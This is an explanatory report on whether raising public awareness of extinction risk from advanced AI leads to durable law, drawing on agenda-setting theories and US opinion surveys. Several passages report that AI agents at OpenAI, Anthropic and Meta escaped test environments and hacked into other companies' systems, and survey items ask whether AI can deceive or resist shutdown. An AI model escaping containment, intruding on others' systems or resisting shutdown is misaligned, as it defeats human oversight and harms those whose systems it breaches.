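# Public Awareness of Advanced AI, and Whether Political Attention Changes Policy

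## From hearing about AI to passing a law: the steps in the argument

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and the more capable systems that companies are trying to build. By September 2026 the US Congress had done little to restrain the AI industry, though some of the industry's own leaders were warning of catastrophe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Some campaigners think the reason is that most voters and politicians have never heard the case for restraint in plain words, and would act if they had. If more voters and politicians knew about advanced AI, would the law change, and would it stay changed?

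ControlAI, a nonprofit that briefs politicians about the danger of human extinction from AI, has built its strategy on the view that raising awareness changes policy. Its paper *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, calls basic awareness the "primary bottleneck" to an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI). If that is right, informing people is the cheapest way to change the law. Otherwise, the same money might do more good paying lawyers to draft bills or keeping a proposal ready for use after an accident.

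### What the words mean

Superintelligence is AI that would exceed human ability across most cognitive tasks. A program that only plays chess better than anyone does not qualify. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the US government would now say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (The New Indian Express, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). The word may therefore appear in official documents about ordinary software.

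A day later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, but even descriptions of this bill define the term differently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary, includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The definition in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* requires an AI to exceed people across most domains, or to be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. A ban that covers systems matching human performance would apply sooner than one limited to systems that exceed it.

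Extinction risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans, for instance because a superintelligent system pursues some goal and kills the people who might obstruct it. A voter who is angry about other harms of AI, such as lost jobs and faked videos, may never have thought about extinction.

Awareness means having heard of something. To measure awareness of superintelligence, researchers can ask people whether they have heard of it, or ask what worries them about the future and see whether they mention it. People who mention it unprompted are aware of it in a stronger sense, but neither answer shows that they understand the idea or have a view on it.

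Salience is the weight a person gives an issue relative to other issues, for example when voting. According to Good Authority, a political science site, people think more often about issues they find personally important, look for more information on them, and may be more likely to base their vote on them. AI has low salience for a voter who distrusts it but chooses a candidate based on grocery prices.

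An agenda is the short list of problems that a government or legislature is actively working on. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Agendas and Agenda Setting* quotes the political scientist John Kingdon, who counted a problem as on the agenda if officials were paying it "serious attention". In August 2026, for example, groups of House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped their test environments, and urged Congress to hold hearings, according to Business Standard's *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*. The escapes were on those members' agenda, if not yet on Congress's.

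Durable legislation is binding law that a government still funds and enforces years after the attention that produced it has faded. A testing requirement for AI models would count if, ten years later, the government still paid inspectors and fined companies that skipped the tests.

### Where the chain can break

Psychologists described chains like this long before anyone campaigned about AI. William McGuire split persuasion into twelve steps, from meeting a message, through understanding and accepting it, to acting on it and making the new view a habit. According to The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm*, each step depends on all the earlier ones, so a campaign that fails at any step fails altogether. *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model*, which describes the design of an American campaign for children's exercise, notes that every stage loses a percentage of the audience.

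ControlAI's own version of the argument is shorter, with four steps. Alfour (2026) lists them in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* as attention, information, persuasion and action. Alfour calls persuasion the easiest step and says the group mostly skips it for that reason.

Passing a law takes more steps than either version includes, because a bill has to get through a legislature. People hear about advanced AI, understand what they heard, become concerned, and give the issue weight when they vote. Then a government or legislature puts the problem on its agenda, someone introduces a bill, the bill becomes law, and the law lasts.

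People can hear about AI without understanding it. Common Dreams inferred from Trump's remarks at the United Nations that he did not know "superintelligence" had a specific meaning. He preferred the word because "artificial" made intelligence sound fake. Repetition helps, but Miotti and colleagues think an average person must see each of their messages at least seven to ten times to remember it.

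Someone who understands the argument for extinction risk may still not be concerned, either because they find it false or because they accept some risk for the sake of cures and economic growth. Miotti and colleagues think that only an extreme minority would risk extinction once they had considered it. They may well be right, but this assumes that people believe the risk is real, which is much of what sceptics dispute.

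The difference between concern and salience is easier to see. In March 2026, GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cited a poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. The analyst Noah Daponte-Smith told the outlet to expect AI to be "background music" in that year's US elections, adding to worries about the economy without dominating the campaign. In CBS News exit polls from those elections (2026), voters choosing their most important issue from a list picked the economy most often, followed by the state of democracy. The risk of extinction may be especially unlikely to motivate people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults by the Social Change Lab, in which extinction did the least of all the AI harms tested to make people willing to act. The trial measured what people said they would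 do, which usually overstates what they actually do.

An issue that does move votes must then compete for officials' time. Signé (2026) points out in *From agenda setting to policy adoption* that attention and resources are limited, so only some problems reach a government's agenda, and some policies that get there never become law. The issue may also reach the agenda in another form. According to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), the closest AI came to being directly on the ballot in November 2026 was a set of local measures on data centers, the buildings full of computers that run it. Ohio alone passed 21 restrictions. Those votes show that people will act on something connected with AI, but a zoning rule for a data center does not govern what a company trains inside it.

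Officials can also set the agenda without much help from the public, while most voters are paying attention to other things. In *Setting the Agenda for AI*, Schiff (2022) studied US policy documents, news coverage and social media from the early years of AI policy and found that experts drove the agenda. Ethical worries got attention, but policymakers largely treated them as part of their concerns about innovation and geopolitical competition. The study predates ChatGPT, so it cannot show how a more attentive public would behave.

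An issue may reach the political agenda without leading to a bill. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which more than 100 British parliamentarians support, asks the UK to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. The group has also drafted a bill, presented it to the prime minister's office, and invited parliamentarians to introduce it.

Turning a bill into law is a further step. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal rules exist, and send some violators to prison for up to 20 years. The Los Angeles Times reported that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. One reader of Alfour's essay argued that attention and information may be enough to get a vague statement signed, but that a law that stops people making a lot of money requires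 lawmakers to accept the worldview behind it. Alfour replied that this distinction was easy to draw in hindsight, now that there are statements but no laws, and described the aim as a series of increasingly difficult public political acts. That is a fair reply, but it leaves open whether the easier acts lead to the harder ones.

After a law passes, a later legislature can repeal it, or leave it in place but cut the money for inspectors. In the United States, federal rules can also override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. GZERO Media noted that by March 2026, Trump had signed executive orders that sought to curb state safety laws.

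### What happens when the odds multiply

Losses at each step from hearing a message to intending to act on it compound quickly. *Good Arts, Good Mental Health®* evaluates an Australian campaign that encouraged people to use the arts for their wellbeing, using a survey of 661 adults in Western Australia. Of these, 24% were aware of the message. Of those who were aware, 49% understood it; of those who understood it, 97% agreed with it; and of those who agreed, 72% intended to act on it. Together, these figures mean that about 8% of the sample passed all four steps, even though hardly anyone opposes the message and acting on it needs no vote in parliament.

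The same arithmetic applies to passing a law. The figures in this table are invented, and they start from the point where a campaign has already gotten enough people to hear about advanced AI. Each figure is the chance that a step succeeds if every step above it has succeeded.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Enough people understand | 80% | 80% |
| They become concerned | 80% | 64% |
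| The issue gains salience | 40% | 26% |
| It reaches the agenda | 60% | 15% |
| Someone introduces a bill | 90% | 14% |
| The bill becomes law | 25% | 3.5% |
| The law lasts | 60% | 2% |

No step is hopeless on its own, but the chance that all of them happen is only 2.1%, or about one in fifty. The table also shows where effort would help most. Raising understanding from 80% to certainty would lift the final chance only to 2.6%, while doubling the chance that a bill becomes law would lift it to about 4.2%.

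Suppose the first step, hearing about AI, starts with a one-in-five chance. A campaign that makes it certain multiplies the final chance by five, whatever the chances of the later steps. With the figures in the table, the final chance rises from 0.4% to 2%. If each of the seven later steps had a 90% chance instead, it would rise from about 10% to 48%. How much awareness achieves therefore depends largely on the later steps. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, calls awareness the necessary first step, which is easier to defend than the idea that the rest will follow. Miotti and colleagues give modest odds for a full international ban, roughly 10% on a budget of $50 million a year and 30% with budgets of around $500 million.

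Success is more likely in real politics than the figures in the table, partly because campaigners can try again. Five independent attempts at 2% each give about a 10% chance of at least one success, though real attempts are seldom independent because they face the same opponents each time. A shock can also raise the chances of several steps at once. If an accident raised concern to 95%, salience to 80% and the chance of reaching the agenda to 90%, the overall chance would rise from 2% to about 7%, and the vote in the legislature would still be the least likely step.

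People also skip steps. In the Australian survey, 89% of respondents agreed with the message, so at least 65% of respondents agreed without having been aware of it beforehand. Kite, Gale and colleagues (2018) observed in *From awareness to behaviour*, a study of another Australian health campaign, that campaigns commonly rely on chains of this sort but researchers have rarely tested them. The chain is useful for finding gaps in an argument, but it doesn't show whether laws really come about in that order.

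### Four answers

People who have thought about the question give four main answers.

1. Awareness is the missing piece: most voters and politicians have never heard in plain terms that leading figures in AI fear human extinction, and most will want action once they do. Miotti and colleagues blame the slow progress on experts who have not been open about their fears.
2. Events and organised interests decide: those who profit from AI will block restraint however many people know of the danger, until a shock makes blocking it too costly. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* accordingly urges campaigners to prepare for a sudden shift in opinion, most plausibly after an AI disaster.
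3. Attention fades too soon: voters and legislators move on before a law passes, or before anyone has secured its budget and its enforcement. A campaign can then win a season of headlines and have nothing binding to show for it a few years later.
4. Attention can push policy toward faster AI development: a government that learns how powerful advanced AI might become may decide to get there first. The public alarm that campaigners hoped would produce restraint then helps to justify a race.

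The first two answers differ over whether people disagree mostly because they are mistaken or because their interests conflict. A reader replying to *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* rejected ControlAI's plan on this ground, as a matter of "mistake vs conflict theory". Information corrects a mistake, but it may do little to resolve a conflict of interest. Miotti and colleagues answer that extinction would kill everyone, rich or poor, so there is little conflict to overcome. That holds for people who are sure of the danger, but a company that thinks the risk is small, or that a rival will build the system anyway, still has a lot to lose from a ban.

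In his speech at the United Nations, Trump said "We will only encourage superintelligence," but he had just applied the word to AI in general. The line shows enthusiasm for AI, but it is weak evidence for the fourth answer, which depends on what he would do if he understood superintelligence in the narrower sense.

### Dates

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: an open letter calls for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
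- May 2023: AI company chiefs and leading researchers sign a one-sentence statement on extinction risk.
- July 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked into other companies' systems.
- Summer 2026: Meta acknowledges a similar incident, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes.
- 10 August 2026: House Democrats release their letters to OpenAI and Anthropic.
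- 22 September 2026: Trump rejects international control of AI at the United Nations.
- 23 September 2026: Sanders and Casar unveil their bill.
- 3 November 2026: the United States holds its midterm elections.

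## How problems reach the political agenda: the main theories

Agenda-setting is the process by which some problems, and not others, get onto a government's agenda. Political scientists have studied it for half a century, and five of their theories bear on whether a campaign about advanced AI can change the law. All five treat attention as important, but they differ over how long it lasts, what else has to be in place before a government acts, and how much campaigners can achieve without a disaster. Political scientists developed these theories by studying subjects such as health care, pollution, oil spills and company takeovers, so the theories' implications for AI are inferences.

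### A problem, a proposal and a willing government

John Kingdon set out the best-known of these theories in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing US officials, congressional staff and lobbyists about health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He wanted to know why governments suddenly take up an idea that specialists have been discussing for years. Today, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis apply the theory to problems that people can think about in more than one way. AI is a good example, since one legislator may see it as a product to promote and another as a danger to contain.

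Kingdon described policymaking as three mostly separate streams. In the problem stream, officials come to treat some condition as a problem, perhaps because a statistic worsens, an accident happens or complaints about an existing program pile up. In the policy stream, academics, civil servants and legislative staff draft and revise proposals, and a proposal survives if it looks workable and affordable to the people who must approve it. In the politics stream, elections replace officials and the national mood shifts.

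A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide. Kingdon called the people who use these windows policy entrepreneurs. They work for years on a favourite proposal and wait for a problem they can attach it to. Most windows close unused because attention moves to another problem before anyone can draft a law from scratch.

A campaign that tells people about advanced AI works mainly on the problem stream. On Kingdon's account, it should succeed if a workable bill already exists and the party in power is willing to pass it. A legislature that is alarmed but has no bill to consider will probably hold hearings and move on. Kingdon also found that presidents, legislators and other visible figures decide which problems get attention, while specialists out of public view do more to decide which solutions are considered. Campaigners could therefore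 put extinction risk on the agenda, but a committee could still choose a milder remedy than a ban on superintelligence, such as voluntary testing. Signé counts a policy as adopted only once a government has selected it from competing alternatives.

Kingdon's theory would look weaker if legislatures often wrote AI laws from scratch within weeks of a scare, or if they repeatedly did nothing while all three conditions held. But it is hard to judge whether the conditions held, because an analyst looking back can find a problem, a proposal and some willing politicians behind any law, and can name something that was missing in any failure to legislate. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, attributes both the theory's popularity and its weakness to this flexibility, since the concepts fit most contexts and most scholars apply them superficially.

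Cairney's remedy is to combine many case studies into one account of what successful policy entrepreneurs do. Nicole Herweg and colleagues (2015), in *Straightening the three streams*, instead wrote hypotheses that evidence could contradict, such as that a condition is more likely to open a policy window the more it threatens a politician's re-election. For AI, the practical safeguard is to write down judgments about the streams in advance, such as that a bill is ready and the governing party wants it, so that later events can show whether they were wrong.

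### Who controls an issue

Kingdon's theory deals with the moment of decision. It is less helpful in explaining why policy toward an industry can stay much the same for decades and then reverse within a few years. Baumgartner and Jones (1991) addressed that question in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. They followed eight issues through the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and car safety, using press coverage, records of Congress and other sources to trace how attention to each issue changed and whether policy changed afterwards.

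In their account, a small group usually runs policy on an industry. The group, which political scientists call a subsystem, consists of the agency in charge, a few legislators and the industry itself. It lasts as long as outsiders accept its view of the issue. In 1955, Americans expected nuclear power to make electricity "too cheap to meter", so they saw no reason to interfere. Two decades later, they thought nuclear power was dangerous and somehow devious.

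Once an industry's reputation worsens, its opponents can take their case to a court, a state government or a rival committee where the industry has fewer allies. Each success draws more attention and more opponents, so change speeds up once it starts. *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems* (1991) uses "subsystem collapse" for changes that let interests unsympathetic to the industry intrude on its policy in critical ways. Limited attention helps explain why this happens so abruptly. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* grounds the theory in political institutions and in the limits on how much decision-makers can consider. Decision-makers leave a quiet issue alone for years, and may change policy a great deal when they finally look at it.

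Attention can also create these arrangements. In 1957, officials at the US Department of Agriculture convinced others that they could eradicate the fire ant, and the government sprayed virtually the whole South from the air. Baumgartner and Jones think a short burst of enthusiasm can shape policy for decades. So a campaign that draws attention to AI while the public mostly admires it may lead to subsidies for the industry and an agency friendly to it. The campaign is likely to lead to restraint only if people come to see AI as a threat and opponents find somewhere to press their case.

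People can agree that something is bad without agreeing on the remedy. Drug abuse and child abuse have no legitimate defenders, as Baumgartner and Jones point out, yet policy on them can range from education and treatment to criminal punishment. Similarly, almost everyone opposes human extinction, but they may disagree about whether to ban superintelligence, test for danger, or try to build a safe version before a rival builds an unsafe one.

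Baumgartner and Jones's theory, too, is easier to apply to past cases than to refute with current ones. It would be weakened if the public turned hostile to AI companies and opponents won in the courts and the states, but the companies' arrangements with the federal government stayed intact. Nuclear power's reputation took about two decades to turn, however, so a few years without a reversal would prove little.

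### Disasters

When an admired technology becomes feared, the cause is often an accident. A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland studied several kinds in *After Disaster* (1997), including hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Under Birkland's narrow definition, the event must be sudden and fairly rare, do harm or suggest that worse harm could follow, and concentrate that harm on a particular place or group. The public and officials must also learn of it at practically the same time.

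Simultaneous discovery stops an industry from managing the news before anyone else hears it. Groups that already wanted change suddenly have proof, and their opponents have to explain themselves. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed an oil-pollution law in little more than a year, having failed to agree on such a law since the 1970s. Hurricanes changed policy less in Birkland's cases, because few organised groups were ready to demand new rules afterwards.

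If AI follows the same pattern, briefing politicians in calm times should have modest effects on its own, and much of its value lies in having organised people and a proposal ready when a disaster happens. An accident should do little to help the campaign if the harm is spread thinly over millions of people or if experts dispute the cause. Birkland treated disasters as one of several routes to the agenda, so an AI law that came from years of persuasion would be consistent with his theory, though it would contradict campaigners who think only a disaster can move governments.

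If a serious AI accident did not change the agenda, even though an organised group was pressing for action, that would be evidence against Birkland's theory. The theory would be untestable if an event counted as "focusing" only when change followed it. Birkland avoided this problem by classifying events as potential focusing events based on their own features, then checking what followed.

### Why attention fades

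Even a dramatic accident holds attention for only so long. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, an essay on the environmental movement, argued that public interest in most major domestic problems rises and falls in an "issue-attention cycle", largely regardless of whether the problem itself gets better or worse. It has five stages:

1. Before the problem is famous: conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but few other people pay attention.
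2. Alarm and enthusiasm: dramatic events, or something else, wake the public up, and people feel confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. Realising the cost: people learn that a solution would take a lot of money and sacrifice, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Decline: some people get discouraged, some suppress a thought that frightens them, and others get bored. By then a newer issue is usually causing alarm of its own.
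5. Limbo: interest revives now and then, and the agencies and programs that the government created at the peak mostly carry on.

Downs expected only some problems to go through the cycle. These generally hurt a minority, usually less than 15% of the population, and stem from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. They are also not exciting in themselves, or no longer are. AI fits this description only partly. The people who have lost work or money to it are a minority, and many others like using it. Extinction would affect everyone, but nobody is suffering from it yet, so daily life doesn't remind people of it. But AI is more exciting than Downs's example of poor public transport, and each new system puts it back in the news.

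The theory implies that campaigners will succeed if a legislature creates rules and an agency before voters focus on the cost, and fail if alarm peaks while the bill is still in committee. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, noted that Downs never made clear whether people realise the cost before or after the government acts. The order matters a great deal because, if people realise the cost afterwards, an agency already exists and will not close just because interest wanes.

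Peters and Hogwood also tested the theory against 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas for which they reported a comparison, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak than before, which supports Downs's view that an issue never quite falls back to where it started. This evidence is weaker than it looks because their final "decade" covers twelve and a half years. After correcting for that, activity in welfare still rises, but organisations in transportation changed slightly less often per year after the 1960s peak than in the 1940s or 1950s. Downs's own example of a surviving organisation, the federal Office of Economic Opportunity, was also short-lived. Congress replaced it in the mid-1970s and abolished its successor in 1981.

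Critics object that some issues stay important for decades. The economy does, since most people feel a recession. The environment is a harder case for Downs's theory, because it is the issue he wrote about. Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, reviewed a decade of polls and concluded that support for environmental protection was more than a product of media attention. According to the conservative blog Power Line, Downs had expected the environment to take longer than most issues to complete the cycle. That fits his theory, since dirty air affects nearly everyone.

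The polls also fit a narrower reading of the theory, in which an issue's salience fades even if support for action does not. When pollsters asked people to name the biggest problems, few still named pollution, though support for action had held up. Downs would be wrong about AI if voters still named it among the country's biggest problems many years after learning what they would have to give up to restrain it.

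### When voters are not watching

Lobbyists benefit when an issue has wide support but low salience. A later article in Resources described Americans as committed to a healthy environment but content to let their representatives decide how to achieve it. Most did not know the arguments for and against a bill to renew Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up toxic waste. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper called such conditions "quiet politics" and studied who wins under them.

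In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, the closing chapter of a book on takeover rules in Europe and Japan, Culpepper (2010) concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." Takeover rules are technical and few voters care about them, so politicians gain little by fighting company managers over them. Legislators defer to the people who seem to understand the subject, who are mostly managers. Culpepper attributes managers' influence more to this deference and their lobbying capacity than to campaign donations. *Quiet politics*, a 2011 review of the book, describes a Dutch committee that might have looked like a failure but served corporate leaders well, because it let them shape the agenda and left them free to act for the time being.

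Higher salience changes this because politicians who think voters are paying attention have a reason to defy business. Mark Smith examined well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, took a position, and American Affairs reports that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. But issues that unite American business are often prominent from the start, so Smith's evidence is less informative about what happens when campaigners draw attention to an obscure issue.

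AI policy began as quiet politics, and experts drove the agenda. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, borrows the term "board room politics" for complex subjects that citizens do not follow. A campaign should weaken the AI companies if it convinces politicians that votes depend on the issue. Awareness without salience won't weaken them, because it gives politicians no reason to oppose a large employer.

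A decade after the book, Culpepper's *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) complicated its argument. Businesses have learned to fight in public. Swiss business associations argued that an inheritance tax would destroy small and medium-sized firms and helped to turn voters against it, although they lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay. Governments also depend on particular companies for growth, as Ireland does on American technology firms, and that dependence has survived decades of political turmoil. Pressure can also divide companies. When the British government made clear after the financial crisis that it would force reforms on the large banks, each bank began to put its own interests first.

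Campaigners could therefore make AI a major issue and still lose, if the companies persuaded voters that regulation would hand the lead to China, or if the economy relied too heavily on those companies. Evidence against the original theory would include companies repeatedly getting the rules they wanted while voters ranked AI near the top, or a strict AI law passing while hardly anyone was watching. Adding dependence on particular firms makes the theory more realistic but less informative, because a defender can use it to explain a company's victory however much voters care about the issue.

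### What is different about a new technology

The AI dangers that most worry campaigners have had few victims so far, and human extinction would have none until it happened. Officials therefore have no worsening death toll to react to, which is one of the ways Kingdon says problems come to their attention. There will also be no bereaved families to keep lobbying after newspapers lose interest, as there have been with drunk driving, so attention may fade even faster than Downs would expect.

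Experts also disagree about how serious the danger is. A legislator who wants to defer to experts can choose which ones to believe, and many of those who know the newest systems best work for the companies building them. The disagreement also makes delay easy to defend, because calling for more study sounds reasonable. Culpepper thinks populist contempt for experts has weakened business, but that contempt may not help campaigners much, because the scientists warning of extinction are also experts.

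Advanced AI has no long-established agency like those that regulate medicines or aircraft, so campaigners don't have to break up an old alliance between an industry and its regulator. The lack of such an agency also makes the first big wave of attention more important. Baumgartner and Jones's history suggests that whatever the government sets up then, whether a watchdog or an office for promoting AI, could last for decades.

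Focusing events are a less reliable way for AI problems to reach the agenda than they were in the cases Birkland studied, because the industry holds most of the information. An oil spill is hard to hide, but a company can keep quiet about what an AI system did inside its own test environment. The public learned of the AI agents' escapes in the summer of 2026 because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them. Unless the law requires companies to report incidents, how many alarming events voters hear about depends partly on the companies.

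### Predictions that evidence can test

The theories would conflict most clearly if AI became a major issue for voters and stayed one for many years without a disaster, yet the companies still blocked every binding rule. Downs would have been wrong about how long attention lasts, and Culpepper about its effect. Kingdon's defenders could blame an unwilling majority, and Birkland's could point to the absence of a disaster. A strict law soon after an accident would do much less to distinguish the theories, because all five can accommodate it.

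| Theory | Attention should lead to restraint if | It should fail if | Evidence against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three streams | A workable bill is ready and the majority wants it | No bill is ready, or the majority is unwilling | Legislatures often draft laws from nothing after a scare, or keep doing nothing when all three conditions hold |
| Subsystem collapse | People come to see AI as a threat and opponents find a friendlier venue | People mostly admire AI, so attention brings subsidies | The public and new venues turn against the industry, but policy stays the same for decades |
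| Focusing events | A visible, harmful accident finds an organised group prepared | Harm is slow, scattered or hidden | Such an accident leaves the agenda unchanged |
| Issue-attention cycle | Rules and an agency exist before the cost sinks in | Alarm fades while the bill is pending | AI stays among voters' top problems for many years after the cost is clear |
| Quiet politics | Politicians think votes depend on AI | People have heard of AI but vote on other things | Companies keep winning when salience is high, or lose when nobody is watching |

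## Surveys of what the public has heard and understands

Telling voters that AI could threaten human survival will not achieve much if most of them already know. American surveys partly support campaigners' claim that awareness is lacking. Almost every adult has heard of AI, but in 2024, 44% of Americans did not know that leading companies were trying to build superintelligence. In one small survey in the summer of 2026, only about a third of people named AI as a likely cause of human extinction without being prompted.

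### Hearing about AI

The most consistent record of awareness comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Pew has asked Americans every year since 2022 how much they have heard or read about AI. The share answering "a lot" was 26% in 2022, 33% in 2023, 40% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in 2026. The share who had heard at least a little rose from 85% to 96%.

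Growth in the share of respondents answering "a lot" slowed from seven points a year to one, but Pew also dropped a short preamble from the question in 2026, which makes the latest change hard to interpret. The answer options matter too. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) offered five answer levels instead of three, and 78% of respondents chose "a moderate amount" or more.

Pew also asked people which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including films like *The Terminator*, and 7% mentioned images and videos. The share of adults who had heard of chatbots rose from 72% in August 2024 to 87% by February 2026. For many people, hearing a lot about AI probably means hearing a lot about a product that drafts emails and answers questions, and they may know nothing about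 what its makers plan to build next.

### Understanding it

Quinnipiac University has polled Americans on how much they feel they know about AI. In April 2025, 12% felt they knew a great deal and 35% a good amount (Quinnipiac University, 2025). Eleven months later, the figures were 14% and 31% (Quinnipiac University, 2026). The total fell from 47% to 45%, which is no real change in a phone poll with a margin of error of 3.3 points (The Decoder, *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*).

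In the same two polls, the share of people who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Americans became more worried without feeling better informed, so concern does not always depend on understanding.

Self-ratings also measure confidence, which varies between groups for reasons other than knowledge. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of 1,128 US citizens that August, 34% of those under 30 said they understood "a great deal" about what AI is, compared with 5% of those aged 65 and over. Young people do seem to know more, but the gap in knowledge may be smaller than the gap in self-ratings. When YouGov (2026) tested whether Americans knew that LLM stands for "large language model", the kind of AI behind chatbots, 60% of Generation Z and 18% of Baby Boomers got it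 right. Even among daily AI users, only 41% did.

However, vocabulary questions can understate what people know, because people can grasp an idea without knowing the jargon. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. Only 47% had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate", meaning make things up, but 74% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definitive.

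Another question in that survey is more relevant to the argument about extinction. About 42% of respondents agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33% disagreed. Someone who believes this will struggle to see how an AI could pursue a goal that nobody gave it, even after repeated warnings from campaigners. The survey came before the AI agents' escapes in the summer of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

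People can also be mistaken about who is building the most advanced systems. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that three times as many Americans thought China was ahead in AI as thought the United States was, although many were unsure. The most capable models at the time came from American companies.

### Knowing what the companies want to build

A year and a half after ChatGPT appeared, 44% of Americans were unaware that leading AI labs were trying to create a superintelligence, according to *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024), a report by the research firm Public First. Only 23% thought that trying to create one was a good idea.

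The report dates from May 2024, so the 44% figure is more than two years old. The other 56% did not say they were unaware, but not all of them necessarily knew. Some may have had no answer, and others may not have wanted to admit ignorance of something the pollster had just told them. Answers would be harder to interpret if the question were repeated now, because Trump has since begun calling all AI "super intelligence". Respondents could truthfully say they had heard of it while thinking only of chatbots.

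Dupont and colleagues also found that 32% of Americans were confident they could explain how modern AI models work. Many respondents thought AI was good at mathematics and bad at sounding sympathetic, which the researchers called almost the opposite of the truth. AI has since become very good at mathematics, so part of that answer would now be correct. Any quiz about what AI can do needs its answers updated every year or so.

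The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, published *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey that lets readers compare what people claim to know with what they get right. The polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and scored them on 16 questions about what AI can already do. About 24% got at least 12 right, 61% got between 8 and 11, and 15% got 7 or fewer. Many knew that AI can recommend films and that it cannot run a successful company. Just under half correctly answered whether AI can deceive people, and fewer correctly answered whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown.

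About 80% of high scorers described their knowledge as only "basic" or "working". They were also the most cautious: 79% considered human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. People who called their own knowledge advanced or expert were less cautious, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development, as did 39% of low scorers. A poll that relied only on people's ratings of their own knowledge would have made it look as though knowing more about AI makes people keener on it.

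The survey can't show that teaching people about AI makes them cautious, because high scorers were also older and more likely to be white and to have a degree. Suspicion can also raise a person's score. Someone who assumes the worst about AI will say that it can deceive people and resist shutdown, and will get both questions right without knowing any evidence for either.

Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of Americans surveyed said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. Respondents answered a minute or two after interviewers explained superhuman AI to them, so the survey doesn't show how many had already heard of it.

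### Naming AI as a cause of extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that promotes public debate about threats to human survival, has measured unprompted awareness since December 2022. It asks people to list three events, from most to least probable, that could cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Anyone who lists AI, robots or computers counts as aware, but "technology" is too vague to count. For each survey, the Observatory recruits 300 US residents over 18 who speak fluent English through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies.

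*34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (short for existential risk) gives the results up to the summer of 2026. The last column of this table adds a standard test of whether each rise is larger than chance alone would usually produce.

| Survey | Named AI | Change | Larger than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | – | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 points | Yes, barely |
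| April 2024 | 15% | +3 points | No |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 points | Yes |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | +10 points | Yes |

The usual margin of error for a share p in a random sample of n people is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p at 0.34 and n at 300, it is 5.4 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 39%. A comparison of two surveys includes the uncertainty of both, so the standard error of the latest rise, from 24% to 34%, is √(0.34 × 0.66/300 + 0.24 × 0.76/300), or about 3.7 points. The 10-point rise is 2.7 times that. If awareness had not changed, a gap this large would turn up less than 1% of the time. The real rise could still be as small as 3 points or as large as 17.

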